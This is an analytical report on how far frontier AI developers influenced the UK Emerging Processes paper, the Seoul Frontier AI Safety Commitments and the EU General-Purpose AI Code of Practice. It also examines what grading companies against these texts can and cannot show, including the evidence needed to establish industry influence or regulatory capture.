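# Industry influence on government frontier AI safety guidance, and what grading companies against that guidance can show

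## Which government documents are used to grade AI companies, and what is the concern?

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of the day. The small number of companies that build them are commonly called developers, or providers in European Union law. Since 2023, several governments have published guidance on how developers should manage the most serious risks of these models, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or an AI system acting outside human control. Raters are organisations, separate from governments and developers, that score developers' safety practices. They can take their scoring criteria from this guidance.

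Three documents are suited to grading AI companies: the UK's Emerging Processes paper of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025. Each gives guidance to AI developers, who helped negotiate its wording to differing degrees. The concern is that a high score reveals less about a company's safety than it appears to, because companies may have weakened the standard, or because the standard may not have been written to define when a company is safe enough.

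### Safety frameworks

All three texts concern company safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it tests its models for, what results would make it act (the thresholds), and what it will then do. For example, the version of Anthropic's framework in force in late 2025 had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The framework required stronger security and tighter safeguards on use for any model that passed this threshold.

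METR, a research non-profit that works on frontier model safety, proposed the idea in 2023, and a first company tried it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks. All twelve covered measures against misuse of a deployed model and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development. Documents that vary this much are hard to compare without a common checklist.

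### Emerging Processes (UK, October 2023)

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, five days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The government had encouraged frontier companies to publish their safety policies ahead of the summit, and it wrote the paper partly as a companion for people reading those policies.

The paper has nine headings. The one closest to a safety framework is "responsible capability scaling", which covers risk assessment before development and release, thresholds fixed in advance, safeguards attached to each threshold, and preparations to pause if those safeguards are missing. The other eight are:

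- model evaluation and red teaming (attempts by testers to draw harmful behaviour out of a model)
- reporting and information sharing
- security, including for model weights, the learned parameters that a thief would need in order to copy the model
- channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- identifiers for AI-generated material
- research on AI risks
- prevention and monitoring of misuse
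- controls on training data

Many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine in July 2023.

Parts of the paper are demanding. It recommends thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also recommends that a company inform the authorities when a model crosses a threshold, and again before deployment. But these recommendations are not binding. The UK government called the paper a "potential menu", told readers not to take it as policy that companies must enact, and left each company to judge which practices applied to it.

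The UK paper lists options, so strictly it sets no floor, meaning a minimum that a company must do to satisfy the guidance. A rater who marks companies on all nine headings treats those options as requirements. That would still be close to what officials had in mind, since one purpose they gave for the paper was that others could "understand, interpret and compare" companies' policies.

### The Seoul commitments (May 2024)

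On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the same set of promises. The companies listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include the large American developers, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

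The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a short text with three outcomes and eight numbered paragraphs. Under paragraphs I to V, companies are to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they will keep within those thresholds, and set out what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all. Paragraph VI covers internal governance. Paragraph VII covers publication, with exceptions for material that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and paragraph VIII covers the role of outsiders. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

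These commitments are voluntary. They name no body to check compliance and include no penalty, so a company that missed the deadline for its framework faced no formal consequence. The provisions on outside evaluation and on governments' role in setting thresholds repeatedly use the words "as appropriate". Ten of the original 16 signatories appear on METR's December 2025 list of companies with a published framework. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

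In the UK government announcement, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, nevertheless said he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies "are doing enough for safety". In the same announcement, Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the signatory xAI, called them "basic safety standards" that could lay the groundwork for domestic regulation. These descriptions are in tension, because meeting a basic standard is weak evidence that a company does enough, even though failing one is good evidence that it does too little.

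### The EU Code (July 2025)

The EU Code, unlike the UK paper and the Seoul commitments, is backed by a binding law, the EU AI Act. Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The category currently includes models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Code supplies the detail on what these requirements mean in practice. The Act itself is vague about this, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) points out.

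Thirteen independent experts gave the European Commission the final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, after taking input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers of models with systemic risk, and it is the chapter that matters for grading frontier developers.

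A provider following that chapter first writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. Before releasing a model, it identifies the systemic risks, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It develops scenarios for how each risk could arise, runs evaluations, and estimates likelihood and severity. It then compares the estimates with measurable risk tiers it defined beforehand. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

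The AI Office also receives a report on each model before release and notice of serious incidents afterwards, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists a duty to give independent evaluators free access to the model as part of monitoring after release, subject to an exception. This is a form of external evaluation, in which people independent of the developer test for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards.

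Two features of the chapter limit how a rater can use it. First, providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, so two companies can follow the same procedure and arrive at very different tolerances. Second, a rater may not see the full frameworks and model reports that the AI Office sees. CSET notes that providers need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only when a model could pose more risk than others on the EU market and publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

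Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Signing the Code of Practice gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice for this purpose until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request. The Commission found the Code adequate in an opinion of 1 August 2025, covered in CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for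 compliance* (2025). Following a harmonised standard also creates a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume the company follows the law. The Act does not extend that presumption to codes, although CSET credits the Code with it.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the European Union's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine providers for intentionally or negligently breaching the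 Act or for failing to cooperate with it, but not merely for departing from the Code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), they covered subjects including safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers from the requests that the Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code is becoming the reference point even for companies that declined to sign it.

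### The ceiling problem

A rater might use texts like these because they are public, specific enough to break into items, and written by someone other than the rater. The items could include whether a company has published thresholds and whether it has stated what it will do when a model crosses one. A company unhappy with its grade can accuse a rater of making up unnecessary requirements, but that charge is harder to press when the criteria come from a document the company signed. METR already prints provisions of the EU Code and of California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, next to the matching passages from company frameworks. METR awards no grades there, but a rater could build a marking scheme from the same layout.

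A minimum standard can be useful for grading companies when most of them don't yet meet it. CSET calls the Safety and Security chapter a minimum standard and, in the same article, judges that it goes far beyond current industry practice. A score against such a standard separates companies that meet it from those that fall short, but it can't distinguish among the companies that meet it.

Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks, the adequacy of their safety frameworks, and their adherence to those frameworks. A rater could turn the eight paragraphs into a checklist with one point for each. Suppose one company hires independent auditors every year to check whether it follows its own framework and publishes their findings, while another publishes a sentence stating that nobody outside the company checks.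 Both have given the required explanation, so both get the point, and both score eight out of eight if they have done everything else. If the public needs independent checks as a safeguard, a company can get full marks without providing them.

This report calls that the ceiling problem. A rater that copies its criteria from guidance cannot recognise any standard higher than the minimum the guidance sets. Using a different document only partly solves this. A rater using the UK paper could tell the two companies apart, because the paper lists external verification, such as independent audits, among its practices for responsible capability scaling. But that list has gaps too, and the UK government wrote in the paper that there were "valuable measures not yet considered".

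The example holds regardless of who put "if at all" into paragraph VIII. Companies may have insisted on it, or officials may have chosen it unprompted, out of caution or to win more signatures. Whether companies weakened the texts is a historical question, and the evidence lies in drafts, meeting records and comparisons between versions. Clear evidence that they did would point towards regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. What a score against a text means is a separate question of measurement. It remains open even if companies had no influence, since a text that officials wrote alone can still omit something important. If a standard was softened at the industry's request, a low score would still be informative, because it would show that a company failed to meet even the weaker standard.

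## What would show that companies shaped a text?

Suppose a government drafts guidance telling developers to keep their safety test records for ten years. A developer meets the drafters and asks for five years in a paper it sends them, and the period in the next draft is five years. This change suggests that the company shaped the text, but the drafters may have shortened the period for their own reasons. Four findings are easy to confuse in a case like this, and each needs different documents to support it.

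| Finding | Documents that can establish it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Access: the company could put its case to the drafters | Meeting lists, calendars, lists of workshop participants | What the company said, and whether it mattered |
| Request: the company asked for a particular change | Lobby papers, consultation responses, letters, minutes | Whether the drafters acted on it |
| Match: the text then moved the way the company wanted | Successive dated drafts, read beside the request | Why the text moved |
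| Cause: without the request, the drafters would have kept the old wording | Drafters' working notes, internal emails, testimony from several sides | Whether the change harmed the public |

Only the last finding amounts to influence in the usual sense, a causal link between what a group wants and what is decided. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compares three ways to look for that link: tracing the steps from lobbying to decision, asking participants and observers who had influence, and measuring how close the outcome came to each group's wishes. Tracing tends to miss influence because private lobbying leaves gaps in the evidence. Asking people shows only what they believe. Comparing outcomes with wishes tends to overstate influence because something else may have caused the outcome. Dür recommends combining methods.

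### What the documents can prove

Access is usually the easiest finding to document, but it proves little by itself. A seat at a drafting workshop, like those for model providers during the work on the EU Code, only gives a company a chance to persuade. Groups also lobby for reasons unrelated to influence, such as keeping their members happy, and they can have influence with hardly any visible contact. Dür gives the example of the EU's Common Agricultural Policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform.

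A written request, such as a company's lobby paper on the EU Code, is stronger evidence because it ties the company to particular wording. Still, the request may be a bargaining position. If a company asks for a clause to be deleted and the clause is only weakened, that may be the result it wanted. Even a company that gets nothing may have stopped an opposing group from winning something worse. Counting successes can also mislead. Dür points out that a group that wins on only 20 percent of the issues is quite influential if those are the issues it cares about most.

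Comparing drafts can show that a text's wording matches that of companies. In *Quantifying the influence of the tobacco industry on EU governance*, Costa, Gilmore and colleagues (2014) studied the revision of the EU's Tobacco Products Directive. They used Wordscores, which places a text on a scale by how often it uses each side's vocabulary, with 0 for the tobacco industry and 1 for public health organisations. The Commission's 2010 consultation paper scored 0.52, its 2012 proposal scored 0.45, and the law approved in 2014 scored 0.40.

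The text moved towards the industry's language, partly because economic terms became more common. Costa and colleagues describe the shift as associated with lobbying, and their method can't show that lobbying caused it. A legislative proposal may well use more economic language than a consultation paper, regardless of who lobbied.

A causal claim needs evidence from inside the process. Peeters, Costa and colleagues (2015) examined the same law in *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive*, using 581 documents obtained under freedom of information rules and 28 leaked from Philip Morris International. Such documents can reveal what a company wanted in private and how officials reacted, but they are hard to get. *Working the System*, a study of British American Tobacco's influence on the EU, draws on a public archive that exists because litigation in the United States forced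 tobacco companies to open their files.

Without such files, researchers often rely on testimony. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their impact to the members who pay them, or to play it down so that opponents don't organise. Officials tend to insist that nobody swayed them, and people also misremember. Testimony is therefore most convincing when people on opposing sides give the same account, or when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a drafter admits to giving way on a clause.

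### Could something else explain the match?

The drafters may have had no legal power to keep the earlier wording. This matters most for the EU Code, which spells out duties in the AI Act. If a company objects that a clause goes beyond the Act and the drafters remove it, the company may have been right. One can check by comparing the clause with the Act and looking for other clauses that went equally far. If the drafters kept those and removed only the ones companies disliked, the legal explanation looks weak. That explanation hardly applies to the UK paper or the Seoul commitments, which don't interpret a statute.

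Pressure from another government leaves dated evidence, such as letters and public statements. If drafters softened a clause before any other government complained about it, foreign pressure is a poor explanation for the change. Foreign pressure is more plausible if the complaint came first, but a company may still have shaped the text by asking its own government to complain.

A company may also request a change because it has spotted a mistake. If a draft requires a test that doesn't work, and the drafters replace it after developers point this out, the request caused the change, but the change should count as a correction rather than a weakening. Reviewers can tell the difference by checking whether the new wording keeps the aim of the old. Replacing a faulty test with a working one keeps it, while deleting the duty to test does not. Engineers with no stake in the company can judge whether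 the fault was real.

A change that companies requested is weak evidence of their influence if others requested it too, as when universities, civil society groups and developers all ask for a clearer definition. Clauses on which no one else shared the companies' position are much more informative, but finding them requires everyone's submissions, not just the companies'.

These checks can support conclusions of different strengths. A meeting list shows that a company had access. A dated request followed by a matching change is consistent with influence. Influence is the probable cause if the new wording is distinctive, only companies asked for it, and legal, diplomatic and technical reasons don't explain the change. Proving influence requires internal records, or credible testimony from drafters that the request changed their minds.

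The standard works badly when influence comes before the first draft. Dür imagines a researcher who sees an EU directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups had no effect, although they had shaped the proposal before the Commission approved it. The researcher may then find no request on file and no change between drafts to compare.

### From influence to capture

Proof that companies influenced a text would still not prove regulatory capture. In the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which then works mainly in that industry's favour. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites this conclusion in arguing against special laws for new technologies. In Stigler's model, established firms support strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because those rules keep new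 competitors out. Later scholars widened the idea of capture to include rules that are too weak.

Definitions of regulatory capture still vary. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó for the one point of consensus, that capture requires industry influence on the policy process. The paper's own definition, adapted partly from Dal Bó, adds that the resulting policy must go against the public interest. Under this definition, it is not capture if a company persuades officials to adopt a good rule, or if officials write a bad rule unaided.

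People disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the answers included 14 goals, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. Two people can therefore agree that a company caused a change but disagree about whether the change amounts to capture.

Information capture is the kind of capture most relevant to frontier AI. Officials depend on developers for much of what they know about the models, so developers can shape how officials see the problem. Wei and colleagues list three ways to do this: companies can steer attention towards some questions and away from others (agenda-setting), release or withhold information selectively (information management), or submit more material than officials can assess (information overload).

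### What policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues relied on interviews because most information about industry influence on AI policy is not public. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with people from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees worked in the United States, and the researchers did not approach anyone who was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

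Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Influence through academia, for example by funding research, came up in 10, and information management in nine. The status that officials attach to technology executives and engineers came up in seven interviews, and influence through the media also came up in seven. Information overload came up in only one.

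Wei and colleagues' examples of agenda-setting include Anthropic's 2023 safety framework and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House that year. Some experts worried that announcements like these set the agenda for regulation. If a government builds its guidance around practices that companies have already published, those companies have influenced the text even if they never asked for an amendment. The guidance may still be good policy, and Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

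Advocacy is easier to count. According to figures for 2023 cited by one interviewee, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. By the standard above, these meetings are evidence of access.

The interviews record what informed people believed about industry influence, mostly in one country and early in AI regulation. They suggest where to look, but they can't show who caused a change to a particular clause. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture, although many were concerned about the level of industry influence. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a much harsher view, describing the industry's control of regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law.

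### Who supplies the evidence?

US federal agencies invite written comments on proposed rules and on questions they are considering, which gives researchers a rare public record of what companies and others tell officials. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 40 such calls for comment on AI from 10 agencies. Of the 13,698 comments submitted, they kept 2,664 after dropping very short ones, mass-produced duplicates and some others. They then used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

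Companies' comments contained less technical evidence than those of most other groups, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with it. Government bodies, universities, civil society organisations and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. All types of organisation commonly cited their own work, but 38 commenters, including companies, universities and civil society organisations, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations.

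Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That conclusion does not extend to other channels, and citations measure only published evidence. A developer's main advantage is unpublished knowledge of its own models, which it can share in a meeting or assert in a comment without citing anything. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, also cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, so some of the industry's evidence may reach officials through associations rather than from the companies themselves.

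The study by Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, but it cites Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Love found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. An official reply to a company's request therefore doesn't show whether the text changed, so researchers still need to compare the drafts.

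### Why consult companies at all?

Developers know things that drafters need to know, such as which safety tests give reliable results, how long an evaluation takes, and how a safeguard affects a model's usefulness. A rule written without that knowledge may require something impossible or leave an obvious loophole. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly where it gives regulators expertise and a clearer view of the technology.

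Companies' useful knowledge is hard to separate from their self-interest. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where experts from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, face a similar problem. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) report in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that critics fear the institutes' productive closeness to industry could affect their impartiality. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry involvement in setting standards under the EU AI Act could weaken the limits on AI systems that act with little human oversight. Drafters can reduce the risk by asking companies for facts and checking them with independent experts before deciding on the wording.

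Company influence can also make a text stricter. The same former staffer suggested that large companies may want regulation to require their existing practices, which would spare them new costs but force competitors to adopt them. A small developer might then need to hire staff for procedures that a large one already follows.

There is little evidence that AI companies are pursuing this strategy. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs billions of dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades, and that other groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, could also try to sway an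 AI regulator. Even so, a search for industry influence that covers only softened clauses would miss this strategy, because a demanding clause may cost the largest companies almost nothing if it describes what they already do.

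## How far did developers shape the UK processes and the Seoul commitments?

UK officials built most of Emerging Processes from practices that companies had already promised or started, so developers clearly influenced its content. The Seoul commitments leave almost every decision to the companies that signed them, but it is less clear who chose that wording. The governments' published documents establish that companies had access to both processes, but they include no company requests or earlier drafts, so they can't show that a company caused a particular clause. More is known about a later text, the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, because people involved told journalists who drafted it.

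### Who contributed to the UK paper?

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's Technology Secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Six did so on 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Emerging Processes came out the same day, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

The UK government wrote on the publication page that the paper brought together thinking from research institutes, academia, companies and civil society, "with whom we have collaborated throughout its development". This suggests companies were involved from the start.

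The acknowledgements at the end of the paper give companies a smaller role. There the UK government thanks outsiders for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices, and no developer is among them. The list consists of four Oxford academics and nine organisations:

- the Ada Lovelace Institute
- the Alan Turing Institute
- the Alignment Research Center
- the British Computer Society
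- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology
- the Centre for the Governance of AI
- the Centre for Long Term Resilience
- the Future of Life Institute
- the RAND Corporation

A separate sentence adds that the government "also shared the document" with the companies publishing safety policies before it came out.

Both descriptions may be accurate. Companies may have talked to officials for weeks without being acknowledged in the paper, or "collaborated" may mean little more than seeing a late draft. The government doesn't say when it shared the document, whether companies commented, or whether officials changed anything in response. The date matters because a company that received the text two days before publication could have corrected a mistake but could hardly have reshaped a 45-page paper.

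Because the paper and the policies appeared together, it is also hard to tell which influenced the other. Companies were preparing their policies while officials were finishing the paper, and the companies saw it before the public did. Where a policy and the paper agree, officials may have borrowed from the company, or the company may have written its policy to match the paper. The direction of influence affects how to interpret the grades that a Cambridge-led team later gave the policies when scoring them against the paper.

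The government thanks people for drafts and comments, so these existed. Researchers could request them, along with officials' correspondence with the six companies, under the UK's freedom of information law.

### How much of the paper was already company practice?

Companies had already accepted six of the headings in July 2023, in voluntary commitments at the White House: model evaluation, information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, identifiers for AI-generated material, and research on risks. The UK government said several companies were "already putting into action" a seventh, responsible capability scaling.

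The UK government presented the other two headings, on misuse and on training data, as its own suggestions, saying that managing the risks would probably take more than companies had already committed to. So the drafters did more than copy the companies' list.

They also asked for a lot under some of the headings that companies had accepted. On external evaluation, for example, the paper recommends giving independent testers:

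- enough time, with more for riskier or more complex models
- versions of the model without its safety measures
- a secure way to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further, so that testers can see what a thief or a hostile user could turn it into
- permission to share and discuss their results, with some restrictions

Following these recommendations would take up a developer's staff time and might expose embarrassing weaknesses, so it seems unlikely that companies asked for all of them. Still, they are only weak evidence that officials resisted the industry, because the paper was voluntary and companies could ignore recommendations they disliked instead of lobbying against them.

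### Where did responsible capability scaling come from?

METR says it introduced the idea of the safety framework in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to try it, with its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. About a month later, the UK government's paper included its own version under a nearly identical name, "responsible capability scaling".

The team that proposed the idea belonged to an organisation that also advised the officials who adopted it. The team, which later became METR, was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, one of the organisations that the UK government thanks for contributing to the paper. The acknowledgements don't attribute specific practices to specific contributors.

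Under this heading the UK government also recommended adapting safeguards to each stage of deployment and sharing details of risk assessments with government authorities and other AI companies. The core idea, setting thresholds with safeguards tied to them and conditions for halting, recurs in many of the later company frameworks that METR compared. That similarity can't show who copied whom in 2023, because companies wrote most of those frameworks after the UK paper appeared. The order of events in September and October 2023 is better evidence. It comes largely from METR, which has some interest in taking credit, but the government's own description of the practice as already in use supports METR's account.

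"Several" may overstate the number of companies, though. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered only three. In October 2023, one company had probably published such a policy while others were still working on theirs.

The UK government seems to have adopted an existing practice that came partly from outside the companies. METR, a non-profit, proposed it, Anthropic tried it, and officials then recommended it to the rest of the industry. Anthropic's involvement probably helped, since officials can more easily call a practice realistic when a leading company already follows it. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about this kind of agenda-setting. METR's role makes it harder to describe the idea as an industry invention, but METR was not fully independent of the industry either, because a group that tests developers' models needs their cooperation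 to get access.

Responsible capability scaling can suit the industry even if the idea came from outside it, because each company writes its own thresholds and decides when a model has reached one. The UK government wrote that companies may make thresholds public and set them in consultation with outsiders, including government authorities, but it did not propose that a regulator set them. The drafts might show whether officials considered that option and whether any company argued against it.

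### Does the paper's light touch point to company influence?

The UK government took care to limit the paper's authority. Besides calling the paper a menu, the government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". It labelled the document as for information only and warned that some measures might prove technically infeasible or undesirable. Many recommendations are worded only as things a company "could" or "may" do.

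This is what a company hoping to avoid obligations would want, but existing government policy could also explain it. In March 2023, six months before Donelan wrote to the companies, the government had set out a "pro-innovation approach" in a white paper on AI regulation. Emerging Processes cited that approach as the reason for proportionate measures aimed at a very small number of companies. A light touch was therefore government policy before the work with companies on safety policies began, though companies may have influenced the white paper.

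The passage on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, is similarly ambiguous. Officials warned that a developer cannot recall such a model and that users may be able to remove its safeguards, but added that the benefits for researchers may in some cases outweigh these risks. Meta, one of the six companies that saw the paper early, releases open models and would have welcomed the point about benefits, but so would many academics. Without a request from Meta for that sentence, or an earlier draft that lacked it, the overlap with Meta's interests is very weak evidence that the company influenced the paper.

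### Who decides under the Seoul commitments?

The Seoul text was a different kind of document because companies signed up to it. Its eight paragraphs describe a series of decisions, each of which the UK and Republic of Korea governments left to the company.

| Decision | Who takes it | What governments contribute |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the model? (paragraph I) | The company | Test results, which the company should consider "as appropriate" |
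| At what point is a risk intolerable? (II) | The company | Input from its home government, "as appropriate" |
| Which safeguards will it use, and are they enough? (III and IV) | The company | No stated role |
| Should it stop developing or releasing the model? (IV) | The company | No stated role |
| Who inside the company is responsible, and with what resources? (VI) | The company | No stated role |
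| What stays out of public view? (VII) | The company | They may receive the withheld details, "as appropriate" |
| Do outsiders take part in checking any of this? (VIII) | The company | They are among the outsiders a company may involve |

Paragraph V, which is not in the table, commits companies to keep investing in their ability to do all this and to take account of emerging best practice and international standards.

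The threshold matters most because the promise to withhold a dangerous model depends on it. Companies "will" set out thresholds at which a risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, but the text doesn't specify who decides what is intolerable. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary of the text, interprets it as leaving that decision to the company, and the rest of paragraph II supports that reading. Governments appear there only as one of several "trusted actors" whose input companies "should" seek. A company must explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, which critics can at least examine.

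The commitments also define "home government" narrowly, as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. This gives the two governments that announced the commitments only a small role. South Korea is the home government of two of the original 16 signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics. The UK is the home government of none, unless London-based Google DeepMind is counted separately from Google. For an American developer, the US government is the only one whose input the text specifically mentions.

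Under paragraph II, the thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements that a company's home government has joined. This is the only outside standard in the paragraph, and the text doesn't name any such agreement.

### What can companies withhold, and what happens if they fall short?

Paragraph VII lets companies withhold information that would increase risk, as well as sensitive commercial information if the harm from disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company itself judges whether the harm is disproportionate. Companies should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home government, again "as appropriate".

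One kind of breach occurs when a model crosses one of the company's thresholds. Under paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, the company then follows the process it wrote in advance and continues only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. This is a serious promise, but the company set the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether its own safeguards worked.

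The Seoul commitments set out no consequence for a company that breaks them, for instance by releasing a model it had promised to withhold. The opening paragraph allows that a company's approach to meeting them "may evolve", and the company need only publish the change and its reasons. Some flexibility is sensible when the science is changing quickly, but a company could raise a threshold shortly before its model reached it, explain why, and still comply with the wording.

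### Did the text get weaker between London and Seoul?

The UK government helped produce both texts within seven months, but the Seoul wording is less demanding on several points. It has no equivalent of the UK paper's two notices to the authorities, only a general provision for sharing details "as appropriate". Companies accepted in Seoul that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the text doesn't mention that independent observers should be able to agree on the answer. It also calls only for an explanation of the part outsiders play, while the UK paper recommends external verification.

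The Seoul commitments are stricter than the UK processes about stopping, however, because a commitment not to develop or deploy a model at all goes further than preparing to pause. If companies had simply been removing whatever they disliked, this commitment would have been an obvious one to remove, although it constrains a company little as long as that company sets the threshold that triggers it.

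The UK paper listed options that nobody had to accept, so officials could include demanding ones without needing companies to agree. The Seoul text was a set of promises that officials needed companies to make, so some of the demanding options would probably have been left out even if no company had asked for their removal.

### Did the companies that signed also write it?

The announcement of the Seoul commitments describes their origin in two ways. In its summary, the UK government wrote that the UK and South Korea "have secured commitment" from the 16 companies, which presents the governments as taking the lead. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, welcomed commitments "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two governments, which gives the companies the leading role.

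In their statements, the companies mostly credit the governments. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, thanked the two governments for "leadership developing a framework". Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, praised them for ensuring that developers everywhere adopt the state of the art in safety. David Zapolsky of Amazon said his company was "proud to endorse" the commitments, which is consistent with someone else having written them.

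These quotes all come from a press release. Ministers have reason to take credit for an agreement or to present it as something companies wanted, and executives have reason to be polite to their hosts. No one quoted explains who wrote the first draft, how long companies had to respond or which phrases changed. Lee's account is the strongest indication that companies helped with the substance, because he was a minister in one of the two governments involved. But "in collaboration" could describe anything from joint drafting to a few phone calls.

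Signing the commitments doesn't show that a company helped write them. The UK and Republic of Korea governments had added more organisations to the list of signatories by 7 February 2025, months after they published the text. Those organisations accepted wording that was already final, and some of the original 16 may have done much the same in May 2024.

Signing shows that each company found the wording acceptable, and that can be a form of influence. If officials draft a sentence requiring annual independent audits and five companies refuse to sign, officials can keep the sentence and lose five signatures, or they can keep everyone by asking companies to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". Experienced officials might expect the objection and write the weaker sentence from the start, in which case companies would have shaped the clause without making a request. The pressure to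 weaken the text grows with the number and variety of signatories the governments want, and the UK government made a point of having companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Something like this may have happened in Seoul. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because the text was voluntary and ministers measured its success partly in signatures.

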